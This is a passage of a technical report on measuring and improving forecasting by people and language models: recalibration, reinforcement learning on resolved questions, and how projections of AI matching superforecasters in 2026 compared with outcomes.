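The informed and the noisy forecasters give the same two answers equally often, but only the informed forecaster's answers vary with the outcome. A single forecast isn't enough to tell them apart, but with forecasts from many people on many questions, the model can estimate how much of the variation is related to outcomes.

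Satopää and colleagues applied it to the project's forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. The last three columns show how much each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the first group's score.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
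| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The first row compares the two groups on 191 questions, with typically 75 untrained and 54 trained forecasters on each. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. It barely reduced bias, although the researchers had designed the course to do that.

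This also explains how discrimination could improve without new information. If a forecaster's judgement varies at random, some unlikely events get high probabilities and some likely ones get low probabilities. Reducing that random variation puts more of the events in the right order.

Superforecasters had more information than other volunteers (0.60 against 0.32 for untrained individuals, on a scale where 1 is perfect foresight), but this contributed less to their lead than differences in noise or bias did. "Information" here means whatever makes a forecast move with the outcome, including following the news and seeing why a fact matters, so it isn't the same as what a quiz measures. Superforecasters also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year against 1.6 in ordinary teams.

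The split depends on the statistical model, which counts overconfidence as noise rather than bias. Part of the "less noise" column is therefore what other researchers would call better calibration. Satopää and colleagues also concede that the noise term may include systematic effects the model leaves out.

### A one-hour test for forecasters

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) notes that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate and finds that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy. A tournament takes months to identify accurate forecasters, so researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities developed a one-hour test. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that this test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian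 reasoning (correctly revising a probability on new evidence) predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

A short test can predict forecasting accuracy much better than the project's quizzes did. The comparison somewhat favors the test, because some of its questions are themselves forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes items in which people give five percentiles for a future number. But the result for base rates and Bayesian reasoning suggests that static questions on those skills might be worth adding to model benchmarks, since developers could score the answers without waiting for any event.

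### Recalibrating a model

The cheapest way to improve a model's forecasts leaves the model untouched and adjusts its probabilities afterwards. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Then

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The researcher chooses the a and b that give the best scores on questions that have already resolved, then applies them to new questions. The number a shifts every forecast up or down. Forecasts move towards 50% if b is below 1 and away from 50% if b is above 1.

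In the first worked example, the overconfident Model B's 95% forecasts came true 70% of the time. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 70% are 0.85, so the right setting is a = 0 and b = 0.85/2.94, or about 0.29. These settings change 95% to 70% and 5% to 30%, as described earlier, and change a new forecast of 80% to about 60%.

An underconfident forecaster needs the opposite adjustment. With b = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. Combined forecasts often need this adjustment too, and the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining its volunteers' forecasts pushed the result towards 0% or 100%.

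Metaculus applied the same method, logistic recalibration, to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The improvement on yes-or-no questions is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the four main models on ForecastGym. It is also larger than the 0.005 improvement from recalibrating the AIA Forecaster, whose forecasts were already more accurate.

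Recalibration keeps events in the same order of probability as long as b is positive, so it can't improve discrimination. If a model can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, recalibration can only help by pulling its forecasts towards the base rate. The settings can also go out of date, because a new version of a model may be overconfident where the old one was underconfident.

### Rewarding a model for its forecasts

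Developers can train the model itself on resolved questions about events that happened after its knowledge cutoff, so the outcomes are available for scoring but, ideally, were not in its earlier training data. The model writes out its reasoning and a forecast, and a program scores the forecast against the outcome. That score is the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

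In the common version, called GRPO, the model answers each question several times and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose four answers give an event probabilities of 40%, 55%, 65% and 80%, and the event happens. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, the answers receive 0.64, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.96. The average is 0.82, so training reinforces the reasoning behind the last two. If the event hadn't happened, it would have reinforced the first two. One question teaches the model very little because the outcome is partly luck. Over thousands of questions the luck tends to cancel out, and the model learns to give honest probabilities because the Brier score rewards them.

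In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this to open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A model that reasons badly will still get about half of yes-or-no questions right, but it will rarely guess the right name. The model gives a name and a probability q that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right and −q² if it is wrong, so a model that always gives q = 0 scores zero.

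When the researchers rewarded only right answers, as an exam does, the model's score fell below zero, worse than if it had claimed no confidence in anything. When they rewarded only the score above, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because it had little to gain from guessing on hard questions. If the best guess has a probability p of being right, an answer that honestly states its confidence earns p² on average, which is only 0.01 for a 10% guess. Adding one point for a right answer cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4% and gave the best accuracy, without hurting the score.

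The first of these results suggests one way exam scores and forecasting skill could diverge. Training a model on problems where only the final answer counts may improve its exam scores while damaging its calibration.

### Three trained models

Chandak and colleagues built OpenForecaster from Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on roughly 52,000 questions that other language models wrote from about 248,000 news articles, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They then tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The models in the test read the same news passages, all published at least a month before the question resolved.

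OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. It named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models. On 86 FutureX questions, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points, but all of these results come from backtests.

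The other two efforts come from companies with products to sell. Mantic enters forecasting systems in Metaculus tournaments. It trained gpt-oss-120b with Tinker, a training service sold by Thinking Machines, which published the results in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Mantic's system first researches each question and writes a summary. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight. From these, the system calculates the chance that the event happens before the deadline.

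Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and tested it on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, on Metaculus's baseline scale, where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The typical probability the model gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%. This improvement is worth about 5 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, at the lower end of the gain Metaculus estimates for a good scaffold.

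Training added less than the research summaries and forecasting tools did. Without them, training improved the model by only 3 points, and the trained model never matched the score the untrained model got with them. Mantic also found that the best mix of five forecasts drew two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the trained model's errors differed somewhat from theirs. But the gain from training is again from a backtest, and Mantic's strong results in live tournaments came from systems without this training.

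Lightning Rod sells forecasting models trained for particular customers. Its Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions it hadn't trained on, while the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211, according to Metaculus's review of forecasting research. Foresight-32B also reached first place in live forecasting on Prophet Arena, though only in the sports category, according to the same review.

Lightning Rod (2026) reports that a later model, Foresight-v3, runs on a single graphics processor and was fourth in July on the tournament leaderboard of ForecastBench, a broader live test. It scored 67.7 on the Brier Index, against 69.3 for the superforecasters. A small trained model can therefore compete live with much larger ones, but the result doesn't show how much the training contributed, because there is no untrained version to compare it with and entries on that leaderboard can use market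 prices.

### Better habits or newer facts?

Training a model on the outcomes of events after its knowledge cutoff could improve its forecasts by teaching better habits, such as starting from base rates and stating moderate confidence. It could also teach the model what happened, since every reward carries information about an event. Only gains from better habits would show that forecasting can improve without added knowledge.

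The second explanation could apply to Mantic's test. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions came from the middle of that period. A news summary from November 2025 may mention who won an election in May, and a model trained on thousands of such summaries could retain some of these facts. The rival models' knowledge ended before the test period began, so only the trained model could have benefited. Training helped less without research summaries, which suggests that the model mostly learned to use evidence. But the summaries are also the most likely source of later facts, so this comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

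It is safer to train on earlier questions and test on later ones. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training a model on Prophet Arena markets, splits its data this way. Chandak and colleagues did the same, training on data up to April 2025 and testing on questions from May onward. Their model could still have picked up facts from early 2025 that helped with the summer's questions, such as who held which office.

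One of their results counts against the idea that the model improved by learning newer facts. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve its answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, although newer facts should have helped with both. The model seems to have learned how to handle one type of question. This fits the idea that training improved its habits, but those habits were narrow, since a general forecasting skill should have carried over to the yes-or-no questions.

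More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected gave away the answer in their own text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question, while training on 10,000 carefully filtered ones made it better.

Some of the gain may come from learning the base rate. Lightning Rod's *Supply Chain Disruptions* describes a model trained to predict disruptions, with a Brier score of 0.079 against 0.120 for GPT-5. The company also gives each model's skill relative to a reference forecast, and both figures imply that the reference scored about 0.095. If the reference is a constant forecast at the base rate, as is usual, then forecasting the base rate every time would achieve about 60% of the trained model's lead over GPT-5, and the remaining 40% is an improvement on the base rate. Training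 also cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.174 to 0.053.

### Effects on static benchmarks

Training OpenForecaster to forecast made it better at judging how likely its own answers were to be right, even on subjects far from the news. Chandak and colleagues tested it without any news on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and this judgment, called calibration, improved on all three. Training that taught only facts about recent events would have little effect on questions about science or history. An earlier version of the work, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also reported fewer hallucinations, or confident false statements, on SimpleQA. A user could make use of the better calibration by having the model answer "I do not know" whenever its stated probability is below 10%.

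These gains are in calibration, not in the number of right answers, so comparing the trained and untrained versions by their usual MMLU-Pro or GPQA scores wouldn't show the improvement.

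## The prediction that models would match superforecasters in late 2026

In 2025, the analyst Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. That October, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' ForecastBench scores and found that it would reach the superforecasters' score in November 2026.

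That date has passed, so the projection is a useful test of forecasting AI progress from a benchmark trend. It was based only on live forecasting scores, so it doesn't show whether static benchmarks could have given the same date.

### How they got the date

The best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Dividing the gap by the rate gives

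(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

The predicted date is May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, and January 2027 if counted from the month of the projection. The published date is between the two, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The simple division can't reproduce that date because it starts from GPT-4.5's score, not from the trend line. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 must have been at about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was about 0.008 better than the line, which equals about six months of progress. A single model's score is partly luck, and the best model is likely to have been lucky, so starting from it tends to give a date that is too early.

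Calculating the interval also requires the full fit, because it depends on how widely the models scatter around the line. The interval probably extends further after November 2026 than before it because a slower rate delays the date more than an equally large increase in the rate brings it forward. At 0.022 a year the gap closes in 11 months, but at 0.010 a year it takes two years.

Bastani and colleagues also made a projection for each question type. They expected models to match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and on market questions in March 2026. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, even though the overall score is the average of the scores on the two types. This can happen because each projection follows the models that are best at its own type of question, and no single model was best at both.

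Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds repeated the projection in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By then the gap was 0.017, and the best models had improved by 0.015 in a year. The overall projected date was still November 2026, with a slightly narrower interval (January 2026 to November 2027), but the date for market questions had moved from March to August.

### Metaculus's later date

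Metaculus projected that its simple in-house bots would pass its Pro forecasters around June 2027. It also fits a line to the best models by release date, and simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result. In mid-2026 the best model on the running leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5, was 16.5 points behind the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, closing that gap would take about 18 months from the model's release in November 2025, or until May 2027.

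Scaffolds don't explain why Metaculus's date is seven months later than ForecastBench's, because both trend lines came mostly from models with simple prompts. But ForecastBench gives models market prices and includes dataset questions, both of which help them, while Metaculus gives its bots news but no human forecasts. Metaculus's Pros are also harder to match, since they forecast anew each season and may be improving, while ForecastBench's superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024. Metaculus's human line can also move, because it is a running average over all the questions that both people and bots have answered.

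The June 2027 date applies only to plain models. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress, so a well-built system would match superforecasters around September 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander (2026) puts plain models only about six months behind specialised systems. Alexander expects plain models to match top humans by the end of 2026, about six months earlier than the June 2027 date.

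### What happened

| Questions | Parity projected in October 2025 | Parity projected in January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | an AI system first ranked above superforecasters on 29 June 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | November 2026 | several systems statistically level in July 2026 |

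The Forecasting Research Institute announced the overall result in July. It tested the hypothesis that each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, so the institute could not reject equal accuracy for any of them. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

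"Statistically level" is an easier target than the one in the projection, which was for the two scores to be equal, because a system can be somewhat worse than the superforecasters and still be statistically level with them if the data are noisy. Parity by the easier standard came about four months before the projected date. The leaders had also come very close to equal scores by July, but it isn't clear that any system had passed the superforecasters overall. A table that the Institute posted on social media that month, which de Neufville shows, still had the superforecasters' median in the top row.

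According to Dominus, Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions on 11 August, scoring 76.6 to their 75.6 on the Brier Index. As of early December, the Institute doesn't appear to have published results from its planned autumn superforecaster round, so the comparison still relies on the 2024 forecasts.

The interval was 25 months wide, so an outcome inside it proves little about the method's precision. But the projection did distinguish between the two predictions that prompted it. Cowen's estimate of one or two years was about right, and Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years was far too long.

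### How much of the success is real

The estimate of the superforecasters' skill is the weakest part of the comparison. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved. Dominus estimates that they beat the market price on those questions by an average of 0.017 in squared error, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Bastani and colleagues estimated that models were improving by 0.015 a year on market questions. At that rate, the uncertainty in the superforecasters' lead alone could move the date when models match them by about a year in either direction. Cassi beat the market by 0.022, and its advantage over the superforecasters equals less than four months of progress.

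The Institute also has to link the 2024 forecasts to the 2026 questions through the models that took part in between, and it concedes that this comparison gets less reliable over time. The new round should help, but Good Judgment argues that after another one-off round the comparison would just start becoming less reliable again.

The predicted date was right partly because developers added scaffolds, a source of improvement that the October trend line did not include. That line came mostly from the Institute's own runs, with basic prompts and no news, while the systems that reached parity search the web and combine many forecasts. In January, xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from a model with search tools and a Python interpreter, and Cassi's wrote its own sub-questions, gathered news and pooled forecasts from o3 and GPT-5. If such a scaffold puts a model nine months ahead, as Metaculus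 estimates, plain models would have reached the same level around spring 2027, several months later than projected.

Market prices contributed too. When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, another model reviews it and may adjust it. This step improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01. That is more than half of the gap that remained in January, and about seven months of progress at the trend rate. Using market prices this way is sensible, but a system that needs them to correct its forecasts has not matched the superforecasters on questions without a market.

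Good Judgment gives two examples from US interest rates. Before one cut, superforecasters kept the probability at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system fell below 90%. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets shifted towards expecting no further rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company chose the examples, so they show little about average accuracy, but they illustrate how a forecaster might beat a system that follows market prices.

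One flaw in the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, as a reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues pointed out. The benchmark compares one model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Matching the median of 39 superforecasters is therefore harder than matching a typical superforecaster. This objection matters less for the latest systems, which combine many forecasts.

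The best evidence for the result comes from outside ForecastBench. Metaculus's bot team was statistically tied with the Pros in the spring and summer of 2026, forecasting live questions without seeing the Pros' answers. The two tests share few weaknesses, so frozen human forecasts or copied prices are unlikely to explain the whole result on both.

### Could general test scores have given the date?

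People had already tried to estimate the date of parity from training compute. Karger and colleagues extended their line relating accuracy to training compute and estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In mid-2025, the post *Forecasting AI Forecasting* converted this threshold into dates. Grok 3, released that February, had used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs were growing 4.9-fold a year. At that pace, a model would reach the threshold around May 2025. The 95% interval for the threshold covers a factor of almost 900 in compute, or more than four years of growth, ending in June 2028.

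The same post also extended trends by release date, each drawn through only three record-setting models. The trend that included unresolved questions reached the superforecasters' score in December 2028, and the one that excluded them reached it in May 2034. Across all the post's methods, the dates spanned nine years. The post's median estimate was mid-2026, which was close to the outcome but didn't match any of the trends. It relied partly on a guess that scaffolds would improve quickly.

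A composite of static benchmarks such as the ECI would have had the same problem. Predicting a date from it requires a projection of the index, a curve that converts the index into a forecasting score, and the superforecasters' score. The last two come only from running a forecasting test. Assuming instead that models will match expert forecasters when they match experts on exams would have put parity far too early, since by 2024 models had passed human performance on many static benchmarks but were still well behind the superforecasters.

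### Predicting one benchmark from others

Static scores predict other static scores fairly well. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. The one-step methods fit an S-shaped curve directly to a model's release date or training compute, x:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

The curve keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. The two-step methods first extend a straight-line trend in a general measure of capability, either the Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of many benchmark scores. They then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a score on the target benchmark.

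Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six static benchmarks, including the knowledge benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For the strongest models, predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the Chatbot Arena rating as an intermediate step reduced the error to 9.5 points, and using the principal component instead reduced it to 8.2. A general measure therefore helps, but the test periods were short, some only two months, and there were few leading models to predict.

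They then used the Chatbot Arena route to make real predictions for January 2026 on three benchmarks, which test agentic skill rather than knowledge. For two of them, they predicted a lower score with a simple scaffold and a higher one with the best scaffolds available. The table compares these predictions with the outcomes Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025, and with the median forecasts of the same scores from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI progress to the public.

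| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (72% after o3) | 54% to 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 55% to 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | not predicted | 60% | 73% |
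| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 2% (24% after o3) | not predicted | 40% | 41% |

The method did reasonably well on SWE-bench Verified, but its forecasts were 16 points too low on Cybench, even with the best scaffolds, and far too low on RE-Bench. It predicted expert-level performance on RE-Bench in December 2026, with an interval of almost eight years, but Gemini 3 Pro passed that level in 2025 on the five of seven tasks that testers ran. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because almost all their data came from models that improved through larger training runs, while reasoning models such as o1 were just starting to improve in another way.

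The projected date can also depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The projected date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with the simple scaffold and March 2026 with the best ones. A forecast of when AI will reach a given score therefore has to specify the scaffold.

Language models can make such predictions too. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked three recent models to estimate how accurate named AI systems would be on a benchmark. When the systems were compared in pairs, the models gave the higher estimate to the system that had scored higher in 77% to 80% of pairs. Assuming that the newer system was better was right for 64%.

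Much of this may come from knowledge of how the systems had already done elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when it saw only a system's name as when it saw the full description. On eight benchmarks released after its training cutoff, it did only two points better than release dates, and the interval included zero. For systems newer than the cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ordering, with 83% of pairs correct.

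If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.68 between the ECI and accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions means that the ECI orders about 74% of model pairs correctly. By this rough comparison, general scores seem to order models somewhat less well on live forecasting than on another static benchmark, though noise in the forecasting scores would explain part of the difference.

However, ranking models correctly isn't enough to predict when they will match superforecasters, because two models can be in the right order while both are far below the superforecasters or far above them. The date depends on the models' level. Shan and colleagues' measure of how much a language model already knows about a benchmark ignores that level, because it removes the average error first and then depends on the order and spacing of systems.

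### How well people forecast benchmark scores

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey were much closer than the two-step method on RE-Bench. On Cybench they were 20 points too low, slightly further off than the method's upper figure. Epoch AI suggests they missed because some didn't extend the existing trend and others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Knowing about reasoning models probably helped the forecasters on the other benchmarks. The survey's organisers updated its reference scores after OpenAI announced o3's results, although some people had already answered.

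Forecasts of effects outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", and it did.

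Other groups' benchmark forecasts were also further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the forecasts of a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel that included Todd. In August 2025, Todd predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, and models reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

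The panel did worse on FrontierMath than the survey, which is odd because the panel forecast later and had more data. The difference probably comes from who answered. AI Digest recruited most of its respondents through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Within the survey, though, people with short timelines were no more accurate than the rest, so a general belief in fast progress doesn't reliably help people predict benchmark scores.

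Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd often assumed a rate between the old and new ones. Second, Todd didn't fully appreciate that equal gains in percentage points can take different amounts of progress. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as much as going from 10% to 12%. A low score that has just doubled can therefore be a sign that much larger gains are near.

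AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years. Systems that match superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions are therefore not yet reliable forecasters of AI progress.

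### When a trend can stand in for an unmeasured skill

The record supports extending a trend on the test that produced it, for a shorter time than the data already cover. Bastani and colleagues projected about one year ahead from two and a half years of data, and the result was accurate to within months. A range of about a year on either side seems reasonable for such a projection. The compute trend was based on about ten models and a weak correlation, so it could not support a date.

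Using a trend in one skill to predict another requires evidence that scores on the two rise together among models of the same age. The ECI and ForecastBench meet this condition moderately well. That is enough to predict that the next generation of models will probably forecast better, and which models will probably be among the best. Predicting when models will match people also requires testing people on the same questions as the models.

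A trend should not be carried over when much of the performance comes from something other than the model, such as a search service, a scaffold or a market price. The gap between Metaculus's bots and the Pros stayed open for a year while exam scores climbed, then closed within a few seasons. A trend also shouldn't be carried over to a different scoring method without a check, because stronger models in one study gave better probabilities but worse long-range numbers for the same worlds. Conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, still need their own test. Policymakers often want this kind of forecast. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

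A direct test, where possible, quickly becomes more useful than any inference from other scores. In simulations by Shan and colleagues, the choice of starting estimate hardly mattered once a system had answered about seven of a benchmark's questions. Forecasting questions are much noisier, so general scores will remain useful as a first guess while the questions resolve.
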